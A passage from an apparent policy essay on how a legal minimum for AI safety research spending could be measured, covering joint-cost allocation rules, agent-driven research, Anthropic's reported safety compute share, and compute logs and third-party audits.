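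Counting no shared resources as safety research is the easiest rule to audit, but it gives a developer a reason to run safety experiments separately even when combining them with other work would be cheaper. If all shared resources counted, a developer could make almost any run count as safety research by adding a small safety component.

A developer can exploit the same weakness in a compromise rule that counts half of a combined run. If it added 10 units of refusal training to another run of 900 units, it could claim credit for half of the combined 910 units, or 455.

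The rule that counts only the added compute would give it 10. The courts treated Union Carbide's production runs the same way under the research tax credit. Of the four rules, this one best suits a floor meant to bring about new research, because it counts only what the developer would not otherwise have used. Its weakness is that the developer has to say how large the run would have been without the safety work. A company short of its quota could claim that the run needed only 800 units for capability, tripling the added amount from 100 to 300 and bringing its total to exactly 500. The auditor would need plans from before the run began, or records of similar runs without a safety component.

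The rule also treats safety as an extra, and assigns the whole cost of the shared foundation to capability. Economists sometimes divide such costs by averaging what each purpose adds with what it would have cost alone, a method known as the Shapley value. If a separate safety run would have taken 400 units, the result is

(100 + 400) / 2 = 250

The same method assigns 850 units to capability, so the two parts add up to 1,100. The developer's safety share would be 9 percent, just below the floor. This method is arguably fairer than any row of the table, but it depends on estimating the size of a safety run that never took place. If the developer estimated 500 units instead of 400, the developer would meet the floor.

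Joint costs may also become more common. After Leike resigned, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that the company needed "harmony of safety and capabilities", as Kahn reports. Combining the two may be a sensible way to build safe products, but a company that does so will have fewer costs that serve safety alone.

### When AI agents do the work

Companies have traditionally divided research costs by recording how staff spend their time. AI agents make those records less useful, because a researcher may spend ten minutes describing an experiment that agents carry out over two days.

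Suppose an engineer spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on safety and the rest on capability. The AI agents she directs use 600 chip-hours on the safety project and 400 on the capability project. Safety takes up 10 percent of her time and 60 percent of the agents' computing. If her week costs $10,000 and each chip-hour costs $3, safety accounts for $2,800 of the $13,000 total, or 22 percent. All three percentages are accurate, so the law has to specify which one to use. Total cost is probably the best measure for a spending floor, because it includes both the engineer and the agents.

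Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index rates tasks on a scale developed by the research organization Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

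By August 2026, Claude worked at AL4 on 26 percent of the measured research, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic rated the work by examining internal records such as Slack messages.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and acknowledged the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. This is a reasonable way to track a trend that nobody measured before, but under a floor or a tax credit, the developer would have money at stake in the ratings, and its models could repeat a misclassification across thousands of tasks. People outside the developer should rate a sample of the same records and compare the results.

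A safety law would have to classify work by its purpose, but the index classifies it by who did it. If an agent reached AL4 in work on both a test for deception and a faster training method, the two tasks would raise the index equally, but only the test would count toward a legal minimum for safety research.

Asking staff to estimate how much agents contribute is not a good substitute. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, reviewed a staff survey about Anthropic's models that the company had used in a risk report. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Staff estimates of how much agent time went to safety would probably have similar problems.

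AI agents are also a joint cost, because one pool of them can serve every project in a company. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The computing an agent uses on a safety experiment is fairly easy to assign to that experiment, but it is much harder to decide how to treat the cost of training the model the agents run on.

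Suppose 3,000 of the developer's 5,000 units went into training that model, and 12 percent of the agents' later work was on safety. If the law let the developer count 12 percent of the training as safety research, the developer's safety total would rise by 360 units, from 200 to 560, and its share from 4 to 11.2 percent, without any new safety work. Health insurers did something similar when they counted general overhead as quality improvement to raise their medical loss ratios. A safety law should count the computing that agents use on safety projects but not a share of the model's training, for the same reason it should not count training automated alignment researchers in general skills.

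Anthropic runs every action by these agents through an automated monitor before the agent carries it out. In August, the company analyzed more than a billion decisions and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Such monitoring is valuable, but using an established monitor is not research, and its cost rises with the amount of capability work the agents do. If the law counted monitoring as safety research, a developer that doubled its capability research could receive nearly twice as much credit for monitoring.

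### What developers disclose

Anthropic also reported in its September post that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of what the company counted as safety work. For research driven by AI agents, the safety share was about 12 percent. The two percentages are shares of different totals, so they can't be added together.

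According to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic counted compute as capability work when the compute advanced safety and capability equally, and it called the results conservative. The joint run in the example was mainly for capability, so under this rule the developer would presumably report 4 percent.

The figures cover only one week and leave out the cost of staff, and no outside auditor had checked them when Anthropic published them. Anthropic cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of a company's attention to safety, because some safety research takes a lot of people's time and little computing. Readers also can't compare the 6 percent with OpenAI's 20 percent, because the totals differ. Anthropic's total is research compute, while OpenAI's was all the compute it had secured, which would include what it needed to serve customers. If research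 took half of a company's compute, 6 percent of research compute would be only 3 percent of the whole.

Anthropic suggested that other developers publish similar figures, although it acknowledged that no standard method exists. Independent ratings do not yet provide such figures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, but no indicator's title mentions safety spending or a safety share of compute. The closest indicators concern technical safety research and support for outside researchers. Five of the companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, answered the institute's survey. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, three months before Anthropic's post. A question about compute shares would be an obvious addition to the index's next edition.

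The institute also found that companies' public commitments were an unreliable guide to their safety practices. That is a good reason to want figures, but if each company divides its joint costs differently, readers won't know whether the company with the higher share did more safety research. Anthropic, for example, could have reported a higher number under a looser rule.

### Fixed rules, project codes, logs and audits

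The simplest protection is to write the allocation rule into the law and apply it to every developer. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a standard classification for the related purpose of limiting how much compute companies use to make AI more capable. They want it to work even when companies reframe their activities to avoid the limit, so in doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

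A safety research floor could borrow this approach by excluding doubtful work unless the developer shows that it qualifies. But Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This makes sense for a limit on capability compute but would be a mistake under a floor that also counts salaries, because a project with 30 interpretability researchers might use few chips and still be one of the developer's most important safety projects.

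Project codes set in advance, like those suggested earlier for written plans, would make it harder to reclassify work later. The software that assigns jobs to chips could enforce them by refusing to start any job without a code, and agents could inherit the code of the project that started them. However, the codes would not stop a developer from labeling its preference training as safety research from the start, and its records would still be consistent.

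Compute logs help measure how much work took place. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of all its workloads. Each entry would record chip-hours and details such as the chip type, user, model and data. The company would then classify the workloads, weight the chips by type and publish the totals. Their sample log lists monitoring separately from research and development, which would prevent the monitoring problem described above.

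Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version. They estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under strong pressure. If this means 6 percent of total compute, it may be accurate enough for their purpose, because a company that had to cut capability research from two-thirds of its compute to a fifth could not hide most of the difference. For a safety research floor, the same error could be too large. In the 5,000-unit example, it comes to 300 units. That is more than all of the developer's dedicated safety work, and it equals the developer's shortfall when none of the joint run counts toward the floor.

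Someone outside the company also has to check the logs and codes. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) recommends regular reports on how companies use their compute, verified by third-party auditors, ideally with government support. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor figures such as Anthropic's automation index.

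Auditors with access to a company may still be unable to publish everything they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually extensive access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing.

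That arrangement is reasonable for a voluntary assessment. If the law requires the assessment, the regulator should receive the auditor's full findings. The public version could omit technical details but should still include the safety share and the rule for joint costs. The developer also should not choose an auditor that gets most of its income from the developer.

As with expert review, auditors should check the largest projects first, especially shared runs. In the example, the joint run uses 22 percent of the developer's compute, and whether the developer meets the floor depends only on how that run is classified. An auditor who spent a month on the run's plans, logs and staff interviews would learn more than one who checked hundreds of small experiments.
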